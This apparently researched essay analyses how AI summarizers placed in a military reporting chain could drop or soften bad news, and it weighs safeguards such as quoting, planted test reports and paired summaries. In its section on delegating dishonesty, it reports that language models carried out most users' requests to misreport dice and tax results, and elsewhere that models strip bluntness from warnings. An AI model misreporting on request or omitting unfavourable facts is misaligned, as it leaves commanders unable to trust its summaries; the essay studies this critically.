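A model has no promotion at stake, but it can pass on only what people give it. Company B's commander might find it easier to admit a doubt to a machine than to the battalion commander, but might also find it easier to give the machine an ammunition figure when nobody has counted. Experiments support both possibilities, though few of them involved soldiers and none involved combat reports.

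### Admitting things to a machine

People who think they are talking to a computer worry less about how they come across. In *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), an animated interviewer on a screen asked members of the public about their health. The researchers told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer, and others that a person in another room was watching and controlling it. They also varied whether a computer or a person was really in control.

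Participants who believed a computer was running the interviewer reported less fear of being judged and scored lower on a questionnaire that detects people presenting themselves too favorably. Who or what actually ran the interviewer made no difference to either score. One participant said of the people supposedly watching, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues asked 24 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress. On the official form, which goes into a soldier's military record, the soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms. They reported 0.33 on an anonymous version of the form and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer.

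The interviewer asked open questions, while the forms offered only "yes" or "no", so the wording may explain some of the gap. In a second study, 126 current and former service members got the same wording from the interviewer and the anonymous form. They reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was clear only among people with milder symptoms.

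A staff could use open-ended questions even if the virtual interviewer adds nothing. Asking "What worries you about the next six hours?" gives Company B's commander a chance to raise a concern about noon, which a box marked "mission capable: yes/no" has no room for.

Company B's report has a name on it and goes to someone who may write the commander's evaluation, so it resembles the official form more than the anonymous interview. But Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people write their answers and seal them in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than they would aloud, even though they know somebody will read the answers later. A company commander might likewise be franker if nobody reacts immediately.

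Military users also have reason to feel watched, even when they are alone with a computer. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, warns in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that messages on government systems are not private and that even members of the public can request them.

Civilian employees have imagined a similar channel for complaints. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote stories about an AI copy of a manager. One manager said workers often don't dare to make requests directly, and a worker in the same group pictured the copy as a safer way to raise concerns. Another manager imagined sending the copy to small groups before a general meeting to find out what was bothering them.

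Participants also feared constant monitoring. One worker wanted an agent to "improve and polish documents before sending them to the manager", but an agent used that way could soften the complaints that the safer channel was supposed to carry. These are all expectations written as fiction, so they don't show that anyone would complain more.

### Lying to a machine

People lie more to machines than to other people when they can gain by it. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (*Honesty in the Digital Age*, 2018) had volunteers from two Zurich universities toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, earning two Swiss francs for each success they reported. Some reported to a person by Skype call or text chat, and others reported to a machine through an online form or a recorded voice.

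Honest reports would average 50 percent successes. Callers reported about 54 percent, and people using the form reported about 62 percent. If nobody reported a success as a failure, callers reported 7.6 percent of their failed tosses as successes, and people using the form reported 23.4 percent. Text chat with a person produced results close to the call, and the recorded voice produced results close to the form. Whether a human was at the other end therefore mattered more than whether people spoke or typed.

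Participants reporting to a machine were almost three times as likely to claim eight or more successes as those reporting to a person. Claims of six or seven were about equally common in both groups. Participants apparently avoided numbers that would look suspicious when a person was listening.

In a second experiment, the researchers let people choose between the form and the call. About half chose each, but likely cheaters chose the form more often. For every extra success people had claimed in an earlier round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. A headquarters that accepts both forms and radio calls could learn something from which units avoid the radio, though a company under fire may have no time to talk.

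These results are consistent with the research on health interviews. In both, people seem to care less about how they look to a machine, which makes it easier to admit a weakness but also easier to lie. An officer embarrassed by the doubt about noon may report it more readily, and a platoon leader who never counted the ammunition may feel less uncomfortable sending "No change".

People may regain some of their reluctance to lie when the machine responds to them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less near a robot or digital avatar that signaled awareness of the situation than when alone, even if it could not intervene. The recorded voice in Zurich only prompted people for their results, but a language model could point out that today's ammunition count is identical to yesterday's and ask when somebody last opened the crates.

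### Leaving the lie to the machine

An officer can also delegate the report to a machine and let it make the result look better than it was. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this kind of delegation with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them. The last column of the table gives invented military equivalents.

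| How participants reported | Share who were honest | Equivalent in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | An officer writes the rating |
| Set a rule for each possible roll | About 75% | "If a company is at 45, report 60" |
| Chose sample reports to train the program | About 50% | "Write it like last month's reports" |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | "Emphasize our momentum" |

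A second study let people choose whether to use the program. About half used it, and the percentages were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the lie people have to spell out. Someone who writes a rule has to tell the program to report a two as a six, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the method to the program and still feel fairly honest.

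The figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat, because only one of the dial's seven settings, full accuracy, counted as honest. A person who turned it at random would have counted as honest only about 14 percent of the time. The main findings held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of these categories. Only a few cents were at stake, though, while a false ammunition report can get people killed.

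Officers will mostly instruct a language model in ordinary sentences. When 390 participants gave instructions this way, about a quarter said they had requested some cheating. There was no clear sign that they requested it more often from the model than from a human helper. But across the dice task and a tax task, the models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent of the requests for full cheating, compared with roughly 25 to 40 percent for human helpers. The models were GPT-4 and others of its generation, so those rates are weak evidence about current models.

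The wording of a prohibition also mattered. For three of the four models, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did not stop most of the cheating in the dice task. A flat ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best. By that logic, "Never leave out a commander's stated doubt" is a better instruction than "Be honest". But such safeguards apply to requests for something false, and an officer who asks the AI to emphasize momentum is not asking for anything false.

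Köbis and colleagues also suggest always leaving people the option of doing the task themselves. After trying it both ways, 74 percent of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves next time.

### How models word an awkward message

An officer may write the report and ask a model only to improve the wording. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game in which players write delicate emails for a company's personnel department. One task was to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm. The researchers compared more than 600 emails by people and models. The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and changed the bluntest ones most.

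One model, a version of Qwen 3, could not write a curt, informal email until it saw examples written by people, even when the researchers asked for the lowest score on both scales. A model rewriting "nobody has sent a damned thing" would probably remove the anger.

Writers have a reason to accept the polished version. GPT-4o, a language model, judged that human emails achieved their goal 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 54 percent for emails by the best models. Human emails rewritten by a model could score higher than both. Human readers might judge the emails differently.

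Nguyen and colleagues then compared ten models as judges. The stronger models preferred more tactful emails, which handled the situation without saying so much that they caused trouble later. The researchers suggest that if models start to sort incoming messages, writers may adapt to what the models reward. A company commander whose blunt warnings were repeatedly ranked low would soon learn to write differently.

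The paper takes its title from Robert Jackall's 1988 study of corporate managers. Jackall found that a manager who discovers a serious problem can't safely report it directly to the boss, who may look negligent for having missed it. Instead, the manager lets the news spread among colleagues until the right people know and nobody is on record as having reported it. That indirectness would be dangerous in a report from the ridge.

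However, the game covered emails from a personnel office to employees, not reports to a superior, and it measured tone, not lost facts. A model can write a courteous sentence that still includes "machine guns at 20 percent." An empathetic message is also not necessarily optimistic. When Huber and Niklaus had models improve short English texts, the texts became slightly less positive on average.

Polite wording might even help bad news get reported. Burke notes that managers use chatbots to ease the emotional burden of giving honest feedback. In Bond and Anderson's experiment, people delayed giving bad news when the recipient could see them. An officer who dreads telling the commander about the ridge might send the news sooner if a model drafts the message.

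### What the headquarters controls

A headquarters that runs the summarizer can shape a report without editing its text, because it writes the instructions, designs the template, decides which sources the model reads and chooses among the drafts.

Suppose a brigade's operations officer instructs the model to "focus on progress against objectives". The officer does so innocently, because the commander has asked how the plan is going and has five minutes to read. The battalion's objectives for the day are to hold the ridge and to reopen the supply road by 10 a.m. Seven messages come in.

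| Message | Likely effect of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Company B is still on the ridge | Kept, as progress on the first objective |
| It has lost the northern half | Shortened to "holding" |
| Its machine guns are at 20 percent | Dropped, because no objective mentions ammunition |
| Its commander doubts it can hold past noon | Dropped, because a forecast is not progress |
| Engineers have filled two of three craters in the supply road | Kept, as progress on the second objective |
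| The third will take until 3 p.m. | Shortened to "work continues" |
| A platoon in Company C has been silent since 5 a.m. | Dropped, because no objective covers it |

The summary reads, "Battalion holding the ridge. Two of three craters on supply road filled; work continues." Both sentences are true, but they omit all five unfavorable facts.

A capable model might do better, since lost ground and a late road are failures against the objectives, and it could also work out that a company needs ammunition to hold a ridge. But the instruction leaves that to the model's interpretation and gives it little reason to mention the silent platoon. The officer could fix most of this by adding, "Then list every loss, shortage, silence and doubt, whether or not it concerns an objective."

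An officer who wanted to hide the trouble could type the same five-word instruction as one who meant well. Like the dial in the dice experiment, the instruction sets a goal and leaves the method to the machine. Editors at US Central Command changed drafts one at a time, but an instruction to an AI shapes every report from every battalion until somebody rewrites that instruction.

The template can have a similar effect. If it has room for only one "key risk", the model must choose between the ammunition and the silent platoon. The source list can exclude bad news even earlier. If the model reads the battalions' situation reports but not the companies' own messages, it can't include a company's doubt if the battalion has already cut it. There may be a good reason to leave out a source, such as secrecy or unreliable information, but Central Command's rule about confirmation shows that a reasonable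 standard can also keep out bad news.

Choosing among drafts is the hardest of these to notice. Language models usually produce a somewhat different text on each run. Suppose each draft has an 80 percent chance of including the doubt about noon. An officer who runs the model once has a 20 percent chance of getting a summary that omits it. An officer who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one such summary (1 − 0.8⁵) and can pick that one because it "reads better".

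This calculation assumes that the drafts vary independently. In practice, one model with one instruction will often repeat the same omission, so extra drafts would offer less choice. Köbis and colleagues again provide the closest evidence on how people choose. When participants could use past reports to pick a person or a machine to report for them, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A staff could also use several drafts to keep bad news from being lost, by checking the original messages for every unfavorable fact that appears in any draft.

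### Who wrote the softened sentence

Suppose Company B loses the ridge at 11:40, and investigators ask who removed the warning. The company commander reported it. At brigade, one officer wrote the instruction for the AI, another chose the sources, and a third approved a summary paragraph that contained no false statement. The software vendor never saw the reports. They can all truthfully deny removing the warning. The US law on false official statements would hardly apply, since nobody knowingly lied.

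Participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops expected this kind of confusion. One manager imagined returning to work having "carried a lot of blame for things your agent said". A worker who followed the agent's advice expected to be blamed if it went wrong, and another thought the agent would be a convenient excuse. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) argues for automating much of the Pentagon's staff work but warns that too much automation would lose "the chain of human accountability".

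Armies can reply that a commander is responsible for whatever leaves the headquarters. That makes the commander accountable for the lost ridge, but it doesn't show which instruction or source list needs fixing.

At Central Command, investigators usually could not tell who had changed a document's tone. If a summarizer stored its instructions, its sources and every rejected draft, investigators could see where the doubt disappeared. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

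The same records could make the company commander more guarded, since people speak more freely when they think nobody is watching. A headquarters could reduce that problem by letting every subordinate unit read the model's instructions and rejected drafts, while limiting who can go back to a company's first message after the battle to judge the sender.

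## How the placement of the AI decides whether filtering grows, shrinks or moves

An army that puts AI into its reporting chain has to decide which reports the software reads and whose summaries it replaces. That choice can matter more than the quality of the software.

In the survival-rate model, the platoon's report takes five handoffs to reach corps. Each handoff passes on 80 percent of the unfavorable facts, so 33 percent of them arrive. Suppose an AI summary keeps 90 percent of the unfavorable facts in whatever it reads. Both rates are invented, so the results illustrate how placement works but don't predict what would happen in a real headquarters.

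### One platoon, four placements

| Where the AI goes | Calculation | Unfavorable facts that reach the corps commander |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| At corps, condensing what the staff already receives | 0.8⁵ × 0.9 | 29% |
| Between company and division, replacing three handoffs | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 58% |
| At corps, reading the platoons' own messages | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |
| The same, after platoon leaders become guarded | 0.4 × 0.9 | 36% |

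An AI that condenses what the corps staff already receives makes filtering worse, because all five human handoffs remain and the software adds a sixth. Even a perfect model could give the commander only the 33 percent that reached corps. This arrangement is also the easiest to install, since nobody's job changes. It may still help a commander who would otherwise leave half the reports unread.

Replacing the handoffs from company to battalion, battalion to brigade and brigade to division with a single AI summary does much better. Those three handoffs together keep only 51 percent of the information, so the AI would be an improvement even if it lost almost half. The relay of medical summaries by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gives this some support, since summaries written directly from the original kept the conclusion more often than those written from earlier summaries.

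When the AI reads the platoon's own message, the only human filter left is the platoon leader who wrote it. The model could then lose more than half of what it reads and still pass on as much as the old chain did. But some models might lose a larger share of the doubts. In RI-Bench, only about a quarter of the witnesses' claims reached the committee's report with any of their limitations attached. At that rate, 19 percent of doubts would reach the corps commander, although a committee report condenses far more text than a platoon's message contains.

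A corps also has well over a hundred platoons. If 150 of them each have four unfavorable facts to report, 72 percent of the total is 432 facts, too many for any briefing. The commander could find them by asking, but the model, or whoever instructs it, would still choose the few that go on the first page.

Direct reading also means that a platoon leader who used to write for a company commander now writes for a general as well. If platoon leaders become cautious and include only 40 percent of the unfavorable facts in their messages, 36 percent reach corps, close to the 33 percent that did before the AI arrived. The filtering has then moved from the middle headquarters to the first report. If platoon leaders report less than the break-even rate of about 0.36 (0.33 ÷ 0.9), the corps commander is worse off than under the old system.

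The company commander is worse off long before then. Only 40 of every 100 unfavorable facts now reach the company, down from 80, and the company is the headquarters that can send help soonest.

Corps staff could easily miss the change. If they compared the AI's summaries with the first reports, they would find that 90 percent of the facts survived, whether platoon leaders were candid or guarded. The comparison would not show that guarded reports had halved what the commander learned.

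How guarded people would have to become to cancel the benefit of direct reading depends on what they are reporting. In the earlier example, doubts survived each handoff only 60 percent of the time, so 8 percent reached corps. An AI reading the first reports would raise that to 54 percent, and the commander would be worse off only if platoon leaders reported fewer than 9 percent of their doubts. Direct reading therefore helps most with the content that the chain loses most often, but a cautious officer is also likely to cut doubts first.

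An army can also keep its human chain running beside the AI. Then 75 percent of the facts reach corps by one route or the other. This is barely more than 72 percent, because both routes start from the same first message. But the brigade staff can still notice that every battalion is short of the same ammunition and send trucks.

### When every report goes through one model

Serious problems often affect many units at once, which gives a commander several chances to hear about them. Suppose ten platoons discover the same fault in their ammunition and report it through ten completely separate human chains. Each report has a 33 percent chance of reaching corps, and the chance that at least one does is

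1 − 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

Suppose one model reads all ten messages, and in 10 percent of cases it misses that kind of problem in every message that reports it. Perhaps the soldiers describe the fault in slang that the model doesn't connect with ammunition. The chance that corps hears about the problem then cannot exceed 90 percent, however many platoons report it.

When only one platoon notices a fault, the AI still does far better than the human chain, at 72 percent against 33. When five platoons notice it, the AI is slightly ahead, at 90 percent against 86. When six or more notice it, the separate human chains do better.

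But chains are never completely separate, since ten platoons in the same division share a division staff. If that staff drops the subject altogether one time in five, the human figure falls to about 80 percent, below the AI's. Ten reports are harder to overlook than one, so the real figure probably lies between 80 and 98 percent.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because it fails for all users at once.

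Using several models raises the limit on accuracy but doesn't remove it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, so no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could score above 94.8 percent. The correlations between pairs of models had suggested that all 67 would fail together on only about 2.3 percent of the problems. An army that compared its models two at a time might therefore underestimate how often they would all miss the same thing.

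The number of models is also a poor guide to how much independent information they provide. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. Human annotators share blind spots too, but fewer, and by the same measure they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on Kohli's three sets of questions.

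The gap may be wider for predictions such as the doubt about noon. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of accurate models were more likely than pairs of weak ones to give the same answer when both were wrong.

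None of these experiments tested summaries of reports, but they do show that an army can't assume two products will fail at different times just because they have different names.

Using several models doesn't always help, though. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects some of the usual objections to relying on a single algorithm but accepts that several provide better information, as long as the single one is no better than any of the others. An army with one good model and three poor ones shouldn't divide its reports among them just for diversity.

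Shared errors are even an advantage when the same model summarizes reports at several levels in turn. If three different models each dropped a random 10 percent of what it received, about 73 percent of the facts would reach the top. If all three dropped the same 10 percent, 90 percent would, because the brigade and division copies would keep everything the battalion copy had kept.

### Which battalion said it would hold?

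Discounting depends on knowing who sent a report. Suppose a brigade commander has learned that 1st Battalion rates itself 20 points too high, while 2nd Battalion is accurate. One of them reports 75 and the other 65, both amber. If 1st Battalion sent the 75, its true rating is 55, which is red. If it sent the 65, its true rating is 45.

A summary such as "battalions average 70 and expect to hold" leaves out information the commander needs. The commander can subtract the average inflation of 10 points to get the correct average of 60, which is amber. But one battalion is red, and the summary doesn't show which one or how badly off it is. "Expect to hold" is even harder to correct, because it means much more from an officer who usually worries than from one who always expects to hold.

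The obvious remedy is to keep the sender's name beside each rating and prediction. This adds a few words, but someone has to check the names, because the browser summaries' most common error was mixing up who had said or done what.

A commander might also be slower to discount what a machine says than what a subordinate says. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which an AI system proposed a plan that ignored resource limits. The team discovered the flaw after thirty minutes of play, but one member still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." This is only a hint, because it is one person's remark and concerns a plan rather than a summary. But if a merged summary presents every battalion's view in the same confident prose, an optimistic view may gain some of the machine's authority.

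Commanders can have the same problem with documents their own staffs wrote. War Room (2026), an Army War College publication, reports that rushed staffs often choose arbitrarily what to leave out, and that the commander then receives a polished product that hides those choices.

### Commanders who sent their own officers

Commanders had ways around the chain of command long before AI. The historian Martin van Creveld called one the directed telescope, a trusted officer or other source that a commander can point at any part of the army. Ideally, in van Creveld's account, the commander learns what to ask from regular reports and uses the telescope to find the answer.

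*The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985) traces commanders' use of aides to check reports, from Alexander the Great to the Arab-Israeli wars. Napoleon found that routine reports lacked detail, often left out morale and were sometimes biased, so he sent aides to check them. He ordered one aide to inspect a corps's infantry, guns, supplies and hospitals, and to report the rumors going around.

In the Second World War, the British field marshal Bernard Montgomery kept six to eight liaison officers, mostly majors, at his forward headquarters. They could go anywhere in his army group and question any commander, and they reported to him in person every day. He asked one of them for "no highlights, exact details" and "the real ammunition status along the front line". Griffin was surprised to find that most of these officers had no ambition for a military career. That may have helped, since they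 had less to lose by reporting bad news than the commanders they visited did.

The British Phantom regiment did similar work by radio. Its patrols sent news from divisions and forward units to army headquarters. In the American sector in Normandy, they usually did so within half an hour of the event. Patrols had to transmit facts, not their own conclusions, and name the source in every message. Those rules guarded against uncertainty absorption and the loss of the sender's identity. Phantom detachments at corps decoded the same messages for the corps commander, so he stayed informed even though the messages bypassed his headquarters.

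The units being observed often resented it. One American commander in Normandy greeted a Phantom officer with "What the hell are you doing here?", and some officers compared General George Patton's liaison patrols to the Gestapo. Suspicion of Patton's patrols usually faded once division staffs learned that the patrols could send nothing without a local officer's approval. But this rule restored a filter, because the unit could object to bad news about itself. General Dwight Eisenhower praised the American system but warned that careless use could damage relations between commanders.

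Griffin's evidence is a set of examples, mostly of famous commanders, chosen partly based on which sources the Army's staff college had on hand. He thought the benefits far outweighed the problems, but noted that some commanders had accepted their observers' reports without question and failed in battle as a result.

Another drawback is micromanagement. Van Creveld wrote that in Vietnam the helicopter served as the commander's telescope. Battalion, brigade and division commanders could circle at different heights above a single company in combat, and their attention sometimes came close to paralyzing it. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, favor using AI to condense reports from the field, but they warn that the added visibility could tempt senior leaders to involve themselves in every tactical decision. A corps commander who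 reads "Doubt we hold past noon" might call Company B and tell it where to put its machine guns.

U.S. Marine Corps doctrine allows the telescope to be a sensor instead of an officer. It holds that telescopes should add to regular reporting, not replace it, and that misusing them damages trust between a commander and subordinates.

An AI that reads every first report monitors the whole army all the time, so it might make platoon leaders more guarded than an occasional visitor would. It also has only the reports to go on, so it can read the ammunition count but can't open the crates to check. A liaison officer on the ridge can get around both the company commander's filtering and the headquarters', but eight officers can visit only a few units a day. The AI and the officers could work together. If the software detected that a company's ammunition count had not changed during two hours of fighting,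 an officer could go and find out why.

### What each safeguard can catch

The table lists five ways a headquarters can change how it writes and checks its summaries, even if it can't send an officer to every position.

| Safeguard | Filtering it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Carry unfavorable items up word for word | Softening and lost conditions between levels | Items that nobody selected |
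| Link every line to the original report | Misleading wording in the summary | Omissions, because a missing line has no link |
| Require a line on the worst plausible outcome | Unspoken doubts, in first reports and later | Stock answers such as "none" |
| Compare two summaries with separate instructions | Slanted instructions and some of a model's omissions | Omissions that both share |
| Plant test reports and count how many survive | Losses after the point where they enter | Anything the first writer left out |

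Researchers have tested parts of these ideas, but on civilian texts, simulated committees and quiz questions.

The relay of medical summaries and Chu and Shen's test with product specifications give some indirect support for passing items up word for word. Quoting need not add much length, since "Doubt we hold past noon" is only five words. But if company commanders know that a general will read their exact words, some may stop writing such things, so this safeguard may itself move the filtering down to them. An army could reduce that risk by attaching the unit's name to the quote but not the officer's, though this would make discounting a little harder after a change of command.

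A link helps only if somebody follows it. RI-Bench's program chairs had all the original documents and still almost always agreed with the recommendation they were given. The software could also list every message that the summary doesn't cite. Company B's doubt would then appear on that list, which an officer could scan in a minute or two.

War Room's article proposes going further, with a system that retrieves facts from trusted military databases instead of generating text. The system is still a concept awaiting operational tests. Retrieval would stop a model from inventing an ammunition figure, but if a platoon had sent "No change" without counting, the system would retrieve that unchecked report.

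When every report must include a worst-case line, an officer who admits doubt no longer stands out. The closest evidence comes from RI-Bench, where agents left out fewer limitations, on average, when their instructions listed their duties. But tired officers may enter the same harmless risk every day.

For two summaries, the mathematics is clearer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. Their formula also applies to omissions. If each model misses a fact with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

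p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each summary has a 10 percent chance (*p*) of omitting the fact and the omissions are uncorrelated, both summaries omit it 1 percent of the time. In one set of measurements of the internal activity of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If omissions were correlated to the same degree, both summaries would omit the fact 4.2 percent of the time for same-family pairs and 3.3 percent for different-family pairs. A second summary from the same family would therefore raise the chance that at least one summary includes the fact from 90 to about 96 percent, and choosing a model from another family would add only about one more point.

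Those measurements came from models judging the same true-or-false claims. They don't show what happens when one officer asks about progress and another asks about losses. If the wording of the request causes the problem, separate instructions could catch more than a second model would.

The staff shouldn't settle differences between summaries by a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the votes didn't show which one. A headquarters, by contrast, can check any item that appears in only one summary against the original report.

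Another easy check is to ask a model opposite questions, such as whether every company expects to hold and whether any company doubts it. If it answers yes to both, the staff knows one answer is wrong without reading the reports. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, such contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that two models shared. The remaining errors were consistent, so the check could not find them.

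Planted reports are the only safeguard in the table that produces a survival rate. RI-Bench's planted limitations work on the same principle. A headquarters could add invented bad news to a copy of the day's messages, run the summarizer on the copy and count how many of the invented items appear in the summary. The test needs a copy because a false report of a collapse on the live network could send reserves to the wrong place.

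The sample has to be fairly large. If 40 of 50 planted facts survive, the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent. If 160 of 200 survive, the range narrows to 74 to 85 percent. The staff should also test losses, shortages and doubts separately, since an average could hide the fact that a model passes on every ammunition count but drops every doubt.

To test the people who write the first report, an army would have to plant a problem instead of a message. In a training exercise, the controllers could remove half of a company's ammunition and compare the company's first message with what they took. This would show whether the company reported the shortage, which comparing summaries cannot show. But the company would learn that its own side had taken the ammunition to test its honesty, and it might trust the next unexpected visitor from headquarters a little less.
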